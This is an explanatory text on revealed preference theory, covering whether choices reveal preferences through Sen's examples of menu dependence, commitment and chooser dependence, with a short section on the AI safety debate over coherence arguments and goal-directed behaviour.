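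Gaertner and Xu also wrote a theory for protests like the newspaper reader's, in which a person may refuse everything on offer. In these cases, even a full list of menus and choices can leave out why an option is missing. The same person might have gone on reading the official paper if the dissident one had closed for lack of readers instead of being banned. The menu is the same either way, so an observer who records only menus and choices will see two different choices from the same menu, as with the shopper and the yoghurt.

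## Can fuller descriptions of the options restore consistency?

If the observer also records why the dissident paper is missing, reading the official paper after a ban counts as a different option from reading it after a closure, and the newspaper reader looks consistent again. Likewise, taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two apples, and the dinner guest refuses only the first. If this is right, Sen's examples show only that an observer has used one name for two options.

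In *Choosing and Describing*, Neumann (2007) argues that the guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake seems to break alpha only because the description of the slices leaves out something the guest needs to know in order to choose. Neumann would include every such feature but exclude norms, so a slice could be described as "the second-largest slice" but not as "the polite slice." Without this restriction, people could describe whatever they took as "the thing I ought to take," and they would then count as taking the same option every time.

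### When no option appears twice

An observer who keeps adding detail will eventually put the whole menu into the description of each option. "An apple" becomes "an apple from a tray with one apple and ten pears", which cannot appear on any other tray. Sen, quoted in *Intentional apple-choice behaviors* (Jullien 2013), called descriptions that change with the menu "quite hopeless in invoking inter-menu consistency". The consistency conditions compare how people treat the same option on different menus, so they apply only to options that appear on more than one menu.

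Bhattacharyya and colleagues show that once each option's description includes the menu it was offered on, no choices can violate alpha, WARP or the stronger conditions. Alpha compares a menu with a smaller menu inside it, and WARP compares two menus that share two options, but menus described this way have no options in common. We can also reproduce the choices with a utility function that gives 1 to every option the chooser took and 0 to every option they left, even if they chose by rolling dice.

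The number of choice patterns that satisfy alpha depends heavily on how the options are described. The slices of 40, 60, 80 and 100 grams form 11 plates of two or more slices, and there are 20,736 ways to take one slice from each plate. The table gives the number of these patterns that satisfy alpha under three descriptions.

| How the observer describes a slice | Patterns that satisfy alpha |
|---|---|
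| By its weight | 24 |
| By its place in order of size on the plate | 8 |
| By its weight and everything else on the plate | 20,736 |

The second description, from Baccelli, labels slices by size rank, so the largest on any plate is "first", the next is "second", and so on. Every plate of three slices is then the same menu, and a plate of two is a smaller menu inside it. The polite guest takes "second" from all of them and satisfies alpha. Alpha still rules out some patterns of choice under this description. Someone who takes the third of four slices and the second of three violates it, because "third" was still available on the smaller plate.

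But that person may just want 60 grams of cake. The 60-gram slice is the third largest on the full plate and the second largest once the 100-gram slice is gone. If we describe slices by weight, this person's choices are consistent and the polite guest's are not. Describing them by their place in order of size reverses this. Only two of the 20,736 patterns, always taking the largest slice and always taking the smallest, satisfy alpha under both descriptions. So Baccelli is right that a new description can restore alpha without making it trivial, but we can't tell from the choices alone which description to use.

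Adding the whole menu to the description of each option is sometimes not enough. Jullien imagines a polite guest called Mike, who leaves the last apple on the plate but accepts it if the host hands it to him. If a drunk guest hands it to him, shouting "to hell with good manners", he refuses. The menu is one apple or nothing in all three situations, so including it in the descriptions doesn't make Mike's choices consistent. The descriptions also have to include who, if anyone, offers the apple, and perhaps what that person says. Sen had no objection to descriptions this full and used them in his later theory. He called them *comprehensive outcomes* because they include how a choice came about as well as its result.

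### Differences that could justify a preference

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed a limit on how finely we may describe outcomes. We should treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. In Broome's example, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But between home and the mountains, he picks the mountains because he thinks staying home would be cowardly.

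Maurice's preferences form a circle, unless staying at home when he could have gone climbing is a different outcome from staying at home when he could have gone to Rome. Under Broome's rule, the outcomes are different if it is rational to care about having turned down a climb out of fear. But the yoghurt shopper can't appeal to the label's wording, because it gives nobody a reason to prefer one pot to the other. The donor who stops giving $10 once a ruinous gift is possible would have to explain why that possibility makes it any better to keep the $10.

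Under Broome's rule, the consistency conditions therefore still rule out some patterns of choice. But the rule relies on a judgement about what people can reasonably care about, and no record of choices contains that judgement. Sen said we would need this kind of outside reference.

Knowing what people in general can reasonably care about may still not be enough. Baccelli imagines that each of Sen's choosers has a twin, who makes the same choices from the same menus and starts with the same beliefs, but has different concerns. The polite guest's twin wants an apple and doesn't care about manners, so he has no reason to leave the last one. The twin of the person who fasts simply wants to eat nothing, so she has no reason to accept a little food when there is no full meal to refuse. The twins are therefore incoherent, unlike the original choosers. Because the choices and beliefs are the same,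 only the difference in concerns can explain this.

Under Broome's rule, both guests satisfy alpha, so their choices don't distinguish them. Manners could justify a preference between the last apple and a spare one, so the rule counts these as different options for both guests. The rude twin's mistake is to take a spare apple over nothing, and then nothing over an apple they like just as much. To recognize this mistake, we have to know that the twin likes the last apple exactly as much as a spare one. No basket could reveal this indifference, because no basket can offer an apple both as the last one and as one of two. We would have to ask the twin or find out in some other way.

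Baccelli uses the twins to choose between two readings of Sen's positive thesis. In the weaker reading, we need to know something about people's preferences to judge whether their choices are consistent, but we can list their options without that knowledge, perhaps by finding out what they believe. In the stronger reading, we need to know something about their preferences even to list the options. The twins support the stronger reading because the polite guest sees a last apple on one occasion and a spare apple on another, while the twin sees an apple both times.

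This also answers Neumann. Being the second-largest slice of cake is a plain fact that involves no norm, but so is being the slice nearest the candle. We include the first fact in the description and leave out the second because we already know which rule the guest follows. Baccelli thinks that defenders of purely internal consistency face a dilemma here. Their theorems require alpha to hold generally, but they can preserve it in Sen's examples only by using descriptions that draw on the chooser's preferences.

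### Writing the concerns down

Bhattacharyya and colleagues make explicit how the description of an option depends on the chooser's concerns. For each option, the economist groups together the menus on which choosing it is the same kind of act, then describes the option as the item together with that group. For the dinner guest, taking an apple from a tray of two is the same kind of act as taking one from a tray of three, but taking the only apple is not. For the diner who wonders about the kitchen, the economist would instead group menus by how likely the steak is to be good, given the menu.

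If the economist puts all the menus in one group, the result is the standard theory. If each menu has its own group, any choices count as consistent. The method can split one option into several but never treats different options as the same, so choices that satisfied alpha before will still satisfy it afterwards. Baccelli does treat different options as the same, calling an 80-gram slice on one plate and a 60-gram slice on another both "second".

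Dietrich and List's theory in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (2016) can do both because it describes options by their properties. It gives a chooser a set of properties that matter in each situation and a ranking of bundles of properties. The chooser takes the option whose bundle ranks highest. For example, Polite Pauline cares about the size of a fruit and about not taking the last of its kind. She ranks every polite choice above every impolite one and, among equally polite choices, prefers bigger fruit. If a basket holds two small apples and one big banana, she takes a small apple. Unlike a ranking of apples and bananas, this ranking lets us predict that she will leave the last mango when she can politely take another fruit, even if nobody has ever seen her choose a mango.

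Whether someone passes the test depends on which properties the economist allows. Weak-willed William chooses like Pauline unless the basket contains a chocolate-covered fruit, whose smell makes him forget his manners and take the largest fruit. If the economist's list covers only size and politeness, William fails, because he takes the small apple over the big banana in one basket and the banana over the apple in another. He passes if the list also includes whether the basket contains chocolate, but Dietrich and List still treat his lapse as an example of limited rationality.

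Dietrich and List give exact conditions under which a set of choices fits some ranking of bundles of properties from an allowed list. If the list includes properties as specific as "being this option on this menu", every possible set of choices meets the conditions. They compare the resulting explanation to answering "I preferred it" when someone asks why you became a teacher and not a banker. They would leave such properties off the list unless there is a special reason to include them.

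They don't think relying on a list of options makes the standard theory of choice arbitrary, since nearly all scientific theories also rest on additional assumptions. For example, when Mercury departed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, the mathematician Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and supposed that there was another planet.

Dietrich and List nevertheless reject the simpler proposal to define each option as a bundle of the properties that matter. An observer doesn't know beforehand which properties matter to the chooser, and the chooser may notice different ones at different times. A slice of cake also remains, in an ordinary sense, the same slice after someone takes the one next to it. Dietrich and List therefore distinguish the options as the observer lists them from the options as the chooser sees them.

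More than one account of the chooser's reasons may fit the same choices, even with a fixed list of properties. Dietrich and List suggest preferring simpler accounts and using other evidence, such as what people say or how their brains respond to particular properties. Such evidence could distinguish the polite guest from the twin. Bhattacharyya and colleagues are more cautious, because people can have countless concerns and an economist can never be sure of covering them all. But they also won't assume that every apparent inconsistency comes from a concern the economist missed.

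### Utility over whole histories

The problem of empty descriptions has also come up in AI safety. Some researchers have used *coherence arguments*, such as the money pump, to suggest that advanced AI systems will pursue goals. They argue that agents accept avoidable losses unless they act as if they were maximizing *expected utility*, the average utility of the possible results, weighted by probability. A highly capable agent should avoid such losses, so they expect it to act like a maximizer.

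In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Shah objected that any behaviour maximizes the expected value of some utility function. Such a function can depend on the whole history of what the agent has observed and done. After each history, it assigns 1 to the action the agent would take and 0 to every other action. A robot that only twitches is then a perfect maximizer, though it isn't trying to achieve anything. The same scoring rule fits every choice when the menu is part of each option, and complete histories, like those options, never come up twice.

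One reply is to let utility depend only on how things stand at a given moment. Mr. Jones then clearly did badly in the money pump, since he ended up with the same property and less money. If utility can depend on histories, he might like the history with all the trading best. But ruling out histories means assuming that the agent doesn't care how things come about, and the dinner guest does care.

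*Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* accepts that Shah's argument is sound but objects that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Simplicity may provide one. We can state a chess program's aim in a sentence and use it to predict moves we have never seen the program make. The twitching robot's utility function is a list of its twitches with a 1 next to each, so we can't write the function down until we know what the robot will do.

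AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* defends a weaker conclusion, that coherence arguments describe a pressure toward pursuing goals. An agent that cares about outcomes gets less of what it wants when its choices work against each other, so it has a reason to make them consistent. This applies only to agents that already care about outcomes, unlike the twitching robot, but training could produce such agents. If developers reward a system for its results, training will tend to remove wasteful habits such as trading in circles. Shah agrees that people will probably build goal-directed systems, but denies that theorems about coherent choice are enough to show it.

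## If the choices are consistent, do they show what the chooser prefers?

If an observer describes the options suitably, sees a choice from every menu, and finds that the choices satisfy alpha, gamma and beta-plus, then a single transitive ranking reproduces every choice. That ranking would not match the preferences of the person who picks alphabetically or the person who always takes the worst fruit, neither of whom was trying to take what they liked best. It can also fail to match the preferences of someone who always takes the option they rank highest.

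### The order below the top

Luce and Raiffa's diner orders fish when the menu offers only fish and steak, but orders steak when it also offers frog's legs, because only good kitchens serve them. Another diner might judge kitchens the same way but love frog's legs.

| Menu | The diner's ranking, best first | Takes |
|---|---|---|
| Frog's legs, steak, fish | Frog's legs, steak, fish | Frog's legs |
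| Frog's legs, steak | Frog's legs, steak | Frog's legs |
| Frog's legs, fish | Frog's legs, fish | Frog's legs |
| Steak, fish | Fish, steak | Fish |

These choices pass every test, and the ranking that reproduces them puts frog's legs first, fish second and steak last. But when all three dishes are on the menu, the diner ranks steak above fish. Suppose the diner orders frog's legs and the kitchen has just run out. A waiter who relies on the ranking inferred from the choices will bring fish, though the diner would prefer steak.

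Sen dealt with such cases in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997). If someone's ranking is the same on every menu, a single ranking can reproduce their choices. Sen shows in Theorem 3.1 that a single ranking can sometimes reproduce the choices even if the chooser's own ranking varies with the menu.

This is because a choice shows only which option came first. With four options, the choice from each of the four three-option menus doesn't show the order of the other two, and the choice from the full menu doesn't show the order of the other three. There are therefore 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 6 = 96 ways to give every menu its own strict ranking without changing any choice. An economist would report the only one that keeps the options in the same order on every menu.

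Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that the chooser's ranking doesn't depend on the menu. The polite dinner guest violated alpha because manners changed which option came first. If every basket had also held plenty of mangoes, and the guest liked those best, the guest would have taken a mango every time and passed, with the same manners.

### Options the chooser cannot compare

The recovered ranking covers every pair of options, but the chooser may be unable to compare some of them. Sen therefore distinguished two kinds of option that a sensible chooser might look for. An option is *best* if it is at least as good as everything else on the menu, and *maximal* if nothing else on the menu is better. The best and maximal options are the same if the chooser can compare all the options. Otherwise, a menu may have several maximal options and no best one.

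Sen's example was Buridan's ass, which starves because it cannot decide which of two haystacks to eat. The haystacks are usually said to be identical, but an ass that is indifferent between them has no reason to hesitate, since both are best. Sen found the story more interesting if the ass cannot rank the haystacks, perhaps because one is bigger and the other fresher. Neither haystack is then best, since neither is at least as good as the other. Both are still maximal, meaning that no available option is better. Starving is not maximal, because either haystack is better than starving. An ass that insists on a best option will starve, so Sen concluded that rational choice requires only a maximal one.

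An observer who sees the ass willing to eat from either haystack will record indifference. Theorem 5.4 in the same article explains why this record always fits the choices. We can construct a new ranking from the chooser's incomplete one by counting x as at least as good as y unless y is strictly better than x. The new ranking compares every pair, because two options can't each be strictly better than the other. An option is maximal in the old ranking, and best in the new one, exactly when nothing on the menu is strictly better than it in the old ranking. The new ranking therefore reproduces every choice, but it records indifference wherever the chooser could not rank two options. Sen warned against mistaking this new ranking for the person's actual preference.

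It matters to the person choosing whether two options are equally good or can't be compared. Suppose someone has offers of a teaching job near their family and a research job abroad, and can't say which is better. The research institute then adds $500 to its salary. If the two jobs had been exactly equally good, the raise should make the research job better, but someone who couldn't compare them before probably still can't. Choosing between the teaching job and the research job, they would accept either one, with or without the raise, though they prefer the research job with the raise to the same job without it. With all three offers open, they would accept the teaching job or the better-paid research job.

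This pattern of choice matches the coffee drinker's, with the teaching job in place of the cup with two spoonfuls of sugar. Both people satisfy alpha and gamma and violate beta-plus. But the coffee drinker accepts either of two cups because they taste the same, and wouldn't mind if someone else picked. The person with the job offers may lie awake over the decision and would be furious if an employer settled it by tossing a coin.

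Even the violation of beta-plus disappears if the person has a habit for such cases, such as always staying near their family when they can't decide. They then take the teaching job whenever it is available, and otherwise the better-paid research job. These choices fit a transitive ranking with no ties and satisfy every condition. An observer would conclude that this person thinks the teaching job is better than the research job, even though the person was unable to say so.

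### Sympathy and commitment

The diner and the job seeker were both at least trying to do well by their own standards. Sen's best-known objection to reading preferences from choices concerns people who aren't trying to do that. In *Rational Fools*, Sen observed that economists can define a person's interests by the person's choices, so that every choice appears to further those interests. Anyone who chooses consistently then appears to maximize their own utility, whether they are "a single-minded egoist or a raving altruist or a class conscious militant". Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, argued against this kind of reasoning in sermons published in 1726.

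Sen thought the approach assumes too little, because we have other ways to learn what people want, such as asking them. He also thought it assumes too much, because a choice may be a compromise among many considerations, and the chooser's own welfare may be only one of these. To separate these considerations, he distinguished sympathy from commitment. Sympathy means that your own welfare depends on how other people are doing, as when hearing about torture makes you sick. You show commitment if you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, even though hearing about it doesn't make you feel worse off.

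Sen illustrated the difference with a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. Boy A tells boy B to choose, and B takes the large apple. A complains that this was unfair. B asks which apple A would have taken, and A says the smaller one. B replies that A has nothing to complain about, because that is the apple A got.

B's reply would be a good one if A would have chosen the small apple out of sympathy. B's enjoyment of the large apple would then have made up for A's smaller one, and A would have lost nothing when B took it. A's anger suggests that he wanted the large apple and would have left it only because taking it was wrong. But if A had chosen first, an observer would have seen him take the small apple and could not have told which motive he had.

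A's anger isn't conclusive, because he might be annoyed by B's bad manners without caring about the size of his apple. The economist Geoffrey Brennan doubts that the story shows commitment at all, while Peacock (2011), in *Sen's Apples*, uses it to explain one type of commitment, following a social norm. Brennan and Peacock agree that A would take the small apple but disagree about why.

Sen gave two definitions of commitment. Under the narrower one, a person acts from commitment if they choose something they believe will leave them worse off than another available option. The wider one also covers someone whose choice happens to be best for their own welfare, as long as that isn't their reason for it, meaning they would have made the same choice even if they had expected it to be worse for them. For example, a doctor who treats poor patients without charge, and enjoys the work more than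 anything else, acts from commitment under the wider definition if they would continue without the enjoyment. We can't tell whether they would from a record of choices made while they still enjoy the work.

Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, points out that someone who acts from commitment may expect any result for their own welfare, from the best available to the worst. Someone who acts from sympathy, by contrast, helps another person in order to feel better, and wouldn't help otherwise. Peacock finds that Sen describes this person as pursuing their own welfare without saying that they maximize it. So an observer who knew exactly how much each choice would benefit the chooser would still have to find out the chooser's reason.

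### Acting on preferences one does not have

The prisoner's dilemma shows the problem more clearly. Two prisoners in separate cells can each confess or keep quiet, and each prisoner's sentence depends on what both do. The table shows the possible results for one prisoner, scored under two sets of preferences.

| What happens | The prisoner's sentence | Score if they want only a short sentence | Score if they also hate to betray a loyal partner |
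|---|---|---|---|
| The prisoner confesses, the partner keeps quiet | None | 3 | 2 |
| Both keep quiet | 2 years | 2 | 3 |
| Both confess | 10 years | 1 | 1 |
| The prisoner keeps quiet, the partner confesses | 20 years | 0 | 0 |

A prisoner who wants only a short sentence does better by confessing, whatever the partner does. If both reason this way, both confess and serve ten years each, when they could have served two each by keeping quiet. In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, Sen imagined that each prisoner instead follows the rule of not letting the other down, so both keep quiet.

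To an observer, prisoners who follow the rule look like people with the preferences in the last column. But they may want a short sentence as much as any other prisoner and follow the rule anyway. When both do so, they get shorter sentences than if both had acted on that wish. An economist who took the last column as a measure of their welfare would conclude that a prisoner is better off spending two years in jail than going free by betraying the partner, but a prisoner who kept quiet purely out of duty might disagree.

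In *Rational Fools*, Sen therefore wanted to replace a person's "one all-purpose preference ordering" with a richer structure, in which people also rank the preference rankings they could have. A prisoner might want only a short sentence but think it would be better to be someone who hates betrayal, and could therefore act like such a person. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) gives the example of someone who likes lamb more than vegetarian food but wishes it were the other way round, and who may order the vegetarian dish for that reason. If they do so every time, their orders will be the same as those of someone who can't stand lamb.

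The philosopher Daniel Hausman thinks Sen creates part of this problem by using "preference" too narrowly. In what Sen called the usual sense, someone prefers x to y if they believe they will be better off with x. According to *Rational Choice Theory, Commitment, and Toward a Rational Basis for Quitting Smoking*, Hausman replies that economists don't commonly use the word this way. He recommends using it for a ranking that takes into account everything that matters to the person, including duties and promises. In this sense, the prisoner who keeps quiet out of loyalty prefers to keep quiet, and commitment helps shape preferences rather than leading people to act against them.

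This makes the theory more accurate about what people do, but it no longer supports the inference that worried Sen. If a preference can rest on duty, satisfying it may not make the person better off, so economists need a further argument before they can use consistent choices to measure welfare. The theory also leaves the reasons behind the ranking unknown. Other replies to Sen redefine preference more radically, so that it no longer describes a state of mind.

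Philip Pettit, an Irish philosopher, raised a different doubt in *Construing Sen on Commitment* (2005). Pettit accepts that people can change their goals out of concern for others. But Sen's further claim, that people can act on goals that are not their own, puzzles him. On the usual account, people act intentionally when they do what they believe will serve their goals. So if I knowingly work for your goal, I seem to have made it one of mine.

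Sen (2005), in *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?*, held that people can follow rules of behaviour that go beyond pursuing their own goals, even when those goals include unselfish ones. He has given the example of an airline passenger enjoying the sun in a window seat. A neighbour asks the passenger to lower the shade so that the neighbour can see a computer game better. The passenger thinks the game is silly and has no wish to help anyone play it, but lowers the shade.

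Pettit's reasoning implies that the passenger must still have some goal, such as being considerate, that lowering the shade serves. We can always describe a rule as a goal, but doing so adds little if the goal is just to follow the rule. Pettit's objection is stronger against the idea that the passenger acts on the neighbour's goal, since the passenger doesn't seem to care whether the neighbour wins or loses. The same question arises for trustees and others who choose in a role. But Sen's objection to revealed preference doesn't require Pettit to be wrong. A passenger who lowers the shade out of courtesy makes the same choice as one who hopes the neighbour will enjoy the game, though their goals differ on anyone's account.

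### What the chooser believes

A prisoner in the dilemma chooses whether to confess, but both prisoners' sentences also depend on what the partner does. So even if we set aside duty and assume that the prisoner acts on the scores in one of the two columns, a confession doesn't show which column the prisoner is acting on.

Let p be the probability the prisoner assigns to the partner keeping quiet. For a prisoner who hates to betray a loyal partner, the expected score is 3p for keeping quiet and 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, for confessing, so keeping quiet is better only if p is more than one half. For a prisoner who wants only a short sentence, keeping quiet scores 2p and confessing scores 2p + 1, so confessing is better whatever the value of p. Someone who confesses every time may therefore be selfish, or may be a loyal person who thinks the partner will probably confess. An observer can't tell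 which without knowing p, however many confessions they see.

Choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences, so the same choice can fit different preferences, depending on what the chooser believes. Hausman centred his criticism of revealed preference theory on this point in *Revealed Preference, Belief, and Game Theory* (2000). Romeo takes poison because he thinks Juliet is dead. He could have waited for her to wake and left with her, but it would be absurd to conclude that he preferred death to a life with her.

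According to the chapter on quitting smoking, we can infer what someone wants, what they believe will achieve it, or what they do if we know the other two. To infer what someone wants from what they do, then, we need to know what they believe. Each inference also depends on many background assumptions, for instance that the person is able to do the thing and has no stronger conflicting wish.

The shopper's beliefs hardly matter when the goods are familiar. Both shopper and economist know what a loaf of bread is, so the economist can assume what the shopper believes without noticing. Beliefs matter much more when people choose among strategies, medical treatments or investments. Some preferences also concern things people cannot influence. The same chapter borrows Hausman's example of a preference for peace over war in the twenty-third century. A person may sincerely hold that preference all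 their life and never face a choice that reveals it, unless telling somebody about it counts as a choice.

Choices might also reveal beliefs. Someone who prefers $100 if it rains tomorrow to $100 if it stays dry presumably thinks rain is more likely. The American statistician Leonard Savage developed this idea into a full theory in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). If a person's choices among uncertain options satisfy certain conditions, including the sure-thing principle, the person chooses as if maximizing expected utility with exactly one set of probabilities. But the probabilities are unique only if each result has the same value whatever state the world is in. When the value varies with the state, economists call it *state-dependent utility*.

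Suppose a homeowner beside a river chooses among tickets that each pay a dollars if the river floods this year and b dollars if it doesn't. The homeowner always takes the ticket with the largest total, a + b. If a dollar is worth the same to them either way, they must think the chance of a flood is one half, since a ticket's expected value is then 0.5a + 0.5b. But they may instead think the chance is one fifth and value a dollar four times as much after a flood, because they expect to need money for repairs. A ticket's expected value is then 0.2 × 4a + 0.8b, or 0.8(a + b), which ranks the tickets in the same order.

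The choices fit any flood probability p strictly between 0 and 1, not just one fifth, if a dollar is worth (1 − p)/p times as much after a flood as without one. At a probability of 1 in 100, it would have to be worth 99 times as much. That seems extreme for most homeowners, but no number of tickets of this kind could rule it out. The observer could learn more by asking how likely the homeowner thinks a flood is or by finding out what repairs would cost, but both are evidence from outside the choices.

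## What does a choice made for someone else say about the chooser?

A guest at a garden party spots the most comfortable chair. They would be delighted if the host told them to sit in it, but the host says nothing, so the guest leaves it free and takes a harder one. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen uses this story to introduce *chooser dependence*, which means that someone's ranking of two outcomes varies with who does the choosing. The guest ranks the comfortable chair above the hard one when the host chooses, but below it when the guest chooses.

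The guest ends up in the comfortable chair whether the host assigns it or the guest takes it. Sen calls the seating alone the *culmination outcome*. Comprehensive outcomes also include how the guest came to sit there, and the guest's ranking of them stays the same. The guest likes being given the comfortable chair best, then sitting in the hard chair, and likes taking the comfortable chair least.

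Chooser dependence differs from menu dependence, because the host and the guest choose from the same chairs. But the two can occur together. Jullien's Mike leaves the last apple but accepts it if the host hands it to him, so he cares both about how many apples there are and about who picks one.

An observer who watches the guest at party after party will conclude that the guest likes hard chairs. A kind host who trusts the observer will then give the guest a hard chair. Watching more of the guest's choices wouldn't correct the mistake, because the guest is the chooser in all of them.

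### One dose and two children

Who chooses can matter much more when the chooser is responsible for other people. In another of Sen's examples, Dr. Chang has one dose of medicine for two dying children. The dose has a 91 percent chance of curing the first child and a 90 percent chance of curing the second, but Chang would rather hold a lottery than pick one of them.

Suppose we describe the outcomes only by which child gets the dose. The expected utility of a fair lottery is then the average of the two outcomes' utilities. If Chang counts lives, giving the dose to the first child is worth 0.91, giving it to the second is worth 0.90, and the lottery is worth 0.905. Other numbers could make all three options tie, but they could never put the lottery first, because an average can't be higher than both numbers being averaged. A doctor who strictly prefers the lottery therefore violates expected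 utility theory.

We can fit Chang's choice back into the theory by including in each outcome how the child came to get the dose. Let f be the extra value, in lives, that Chang places on deciding by lottery. The lottery is then worth 0.905 + f, so Chang prefers it if f is more than 0.005. If the second child's chance were only 50 percent, the lottery would be worth 0.705 + f, and f would have to be more than 0.205. An observer could estimate f by varying the chances.

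The observer still wouldn't know why Chang values it. Chang may think that each child deserves an equal chance, or may be unable to bear turning a child away. Suppose a colleague takes over. If Chang cares about equal chances, Chang will want the colleague to hold a lottery too. If Chang only dreads choosing, Chang will no longer prefer a lottery and will be relieved to hear that the colleague has given the dose to the first child.

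Sen also discusses an example from the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch. After dinner, Frisch's wife offers him a tray with two different cakes and tells him to help himself. He knows which one he would enjoy more but considers this irrelevant. He wants to know which one his wife prefers so that he can take the other.

Suppose Frisch and his wife both prefer the chocolate cake to the lemon one, so he takes the lemon. He may do this out of sympathy, because he gets more pleasure from seeing her enjoy the chocolate cake than from eating it himself. He may instead believe that whoever chooses first ought to leave the better cake. Both motives would lead him to make the same choices from the tray. To tell them apart, we could let his wife hand out the cakes and see how he reacts if she gives him the chocolate one. If he acts from sympathy, he will wish she had kept it. If he was only following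 a rule for people who choose first, he can enjoy it with a clear conscience.

Frisch also has to guess what his wife likes. If he wrongly believes she prefers lemon, he will take the chocolate cake, and an observer who knows her tastes but not his belief will think he is selfish.

### Four reasons for ordering soup

Frisch ate one of the cakes himself, but people also make choices that affect only someone else. Suppose someone orders soup instead of curry for a friend who is still parking the car. The table lists four possible reasons and, for each, a discovery or change that would lead the person to order the curry.

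| Why they order soup | What would make them order curry |
|---|---|
| They order what they would want themselves, and they like soup | Going off soup |
| They think the friend likes soup | Learning that the friend prefers curry |
| They think soup is better for the friend | Learning that the curry is healthier |
| The friend told them to order whatever was cheapest | Learning that the curry costs less |

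Someone with any one of these reasons could order soup from every menu and pass every consistency test. To find out which reason they have, an experimenter must vary one item in the right-hand column while keeping the others fixed, or measure the items separately. This is difficult because the reasons influence one another. For example, people who like soup may assume that their friends do too.

### Giving according to GARP

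Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, tested whether people are consistent when they share money. They had 176 economics students divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous fellow student. Each student did this 8 or 11 times, with 40 to 100 tokens each time. The value of a token depended on who got it. In one problem, a student had 60 tokens, each worth one point if kept and two if passed on. A point was worth 10 cents, and the experimenters carried out one of each student's divisions, chosen at random. Changing the value of the tokens changed the price of giving, so the experimenters could apply GARP as they would to shopping choices.

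The table shows how three kinds of student would divide 60 tokens at two prices. Each pair gives the student's own points first, then the other person's.

| What the student wants | Tokens worth 1 if kept, 2 if passed on | Tokens worth 2 if kept, 1 if passed on |
|---|---|---|
| As many points as possible for themselves | 60 and 0 | 120 and 0 |
| The same number of points for both | 40 and 40 | 40 and 40 |
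| The largest total | 0 and 120 | 120 and 0 |

All three students satisfy GARP. A student would violate it by keeping every token in the first problem and giving every token away in the second. The student would then get 60 and the other person 0 in the first problem, and the reverse in the second. In each problem, the student could have produced the result they chose in the other and had 30 tokens left. Even this pattern might be deliberate, if the student believes that a gift is only worth making when it is expensive.

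Eighteen of the 176 students violated WARP, the strong axiom or GARP at least once. For 14 of them, tiny changes to their divisions would have removed every violation of GARP, and Andreoni and Miller counted only three students as seriously inconsistent. The test was fairly demanding, since simulated students who divided the tokens at random failed it 78 percent of the time when given 8 problems and 95 percent of the time when given 11.

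The students were consistent in different ways. Forty of them always kept everything, 25 always gave both people the same amount, and 11 gave the tokens to whoever would get more from them. Andreoni and Miller matched each of the other 100 to the closest of these patterns. They then estimated utility functions for the groups and used them to predict that between 6 and 22 percent of choices in a prisoner's dilemma from an earlier experiment would be cooperative. The actual figure was 20 percent, so the students' choices about tokens were some guide to what people do elsewhere.

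This design largely rules out two of the four reasons for choosing something for another person. Nearly everyone likes money, so the students didn't have to guess at the recipient's tastes, and they knew nothing about the recipient that would help them judge what was good for that person. But the choices don't show whether a student who always split the points equally enjoyed being fair or felt obliged to be. A student who felt obliged would be acting from commitment, and might be glad if someone else made an unequal division in their favour.

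A comparison with other experiments suggests that some people give because others can see what they give. When a token was worth the same to both people, Andreoni and Miller's students gave away 23 percent on average. In two other studies that Andreoni and Miller mention, even the experimenters could not know who gave what, and people gave 9 and 15 percent. These studies involved different people, so anonymity may not explain the whole difference. But someone who cared only about how the money was divided would have no reason to give less when nobody could find out.

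The last session included a test of the assumption that people prefer more to less. Thirty-four students received fixed divisions, such as 10 tokens for themselves and 130 for the other person, and chose how much each token would be worth, from 0 to 10 cents. Choosing less than 10 cents left both people poorer, but eight students did so at least once, mostly when the other person had more tokens. No utility function that rises with both people's earnings can fit those choices. Four of the eight still chose consistently with convex preferences, in which a mixture of two results is at least as good as the worse of them. They may have disliked being far behind.

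### Taking options away

People disagree more about what is good for someone when the choice is between having money now and having more of it later. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, used such choices to study why people restrict what others can do. In Cologne in 2018, they asked 303 people, whom they called Choice Architects, to decide which options a later participant, the Chooser, would have. One of the menus contained these three options:

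- €15 in six months
- €2 today and €9 in six months
- €4 today and €2 in six months

Architects could remove one or two of the Chooser's three options. The design ruled out other explanations for doing so. Architects could warn the Chooser against an option without removing it, so they didn't need to remove one to express an opinion. The Chooser ranked all three options without knowing which were available, then received the highest-ranked one that remained, so removing an option couldn't spare the Chooser any effort or temptation. Architects earned the same whatever they did.

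The architects removed the least patient option in 33 percent of decisions, the middle one in 12 percent and the most patient one in 5 percent. When they removed an option, they said 65 percent of the time that the smaller menu was better for the Chooser and about 26 percent of the time that it was worse. Thirty-eight percent of the architects never removed anything.

Some people may enjoy controlling others and describe this as helpful. To test this possibility, Ambuehl and colleagues replaced the delayed payments with immediate ones in an experimental currency. Only the Chooser knew the exchange rate, so the architect had no reason to think the Chooser valued the currency wrongly. Architects removed an option and called this helpful in 26 percent of decisions in the original version and 12 percent with the currency. More than half of the original interventions therefore seem to depend on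 disapproval of impatience, but the rest need another explanation, such as a wish to prevent careless mistakes.

Economists often defend such restrictions by saying that immediate rewards tempt people into choices that don't reflect what they really want. If the architects agreed, they should have intervened less when the experimenters postponed every payment by a week, since no payment was then immediate. After this change, the architects chose more patiently for themselves and expected the Choosers to do the same, but they restricted the Choosers at least as much as before. They seem to have disapproved of impatience even when immediate temptation didn't cause it.

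The architects did pay some attention to what the Choosers thought. Each Chooser picked one of four descriptions of themselves, and the architects decided what to allow for each description. The largest immediate payment they allowed was on average 31 cents lower for Choosers who said they were impatient and often regretted their decisions than for Choosers who said they were impatient and happy about it. Both descriptions suggest that the Chooser will want money early, so this comparison helps separate what the architects believed the Chooser would take from what they believed would be good for the Chooser.

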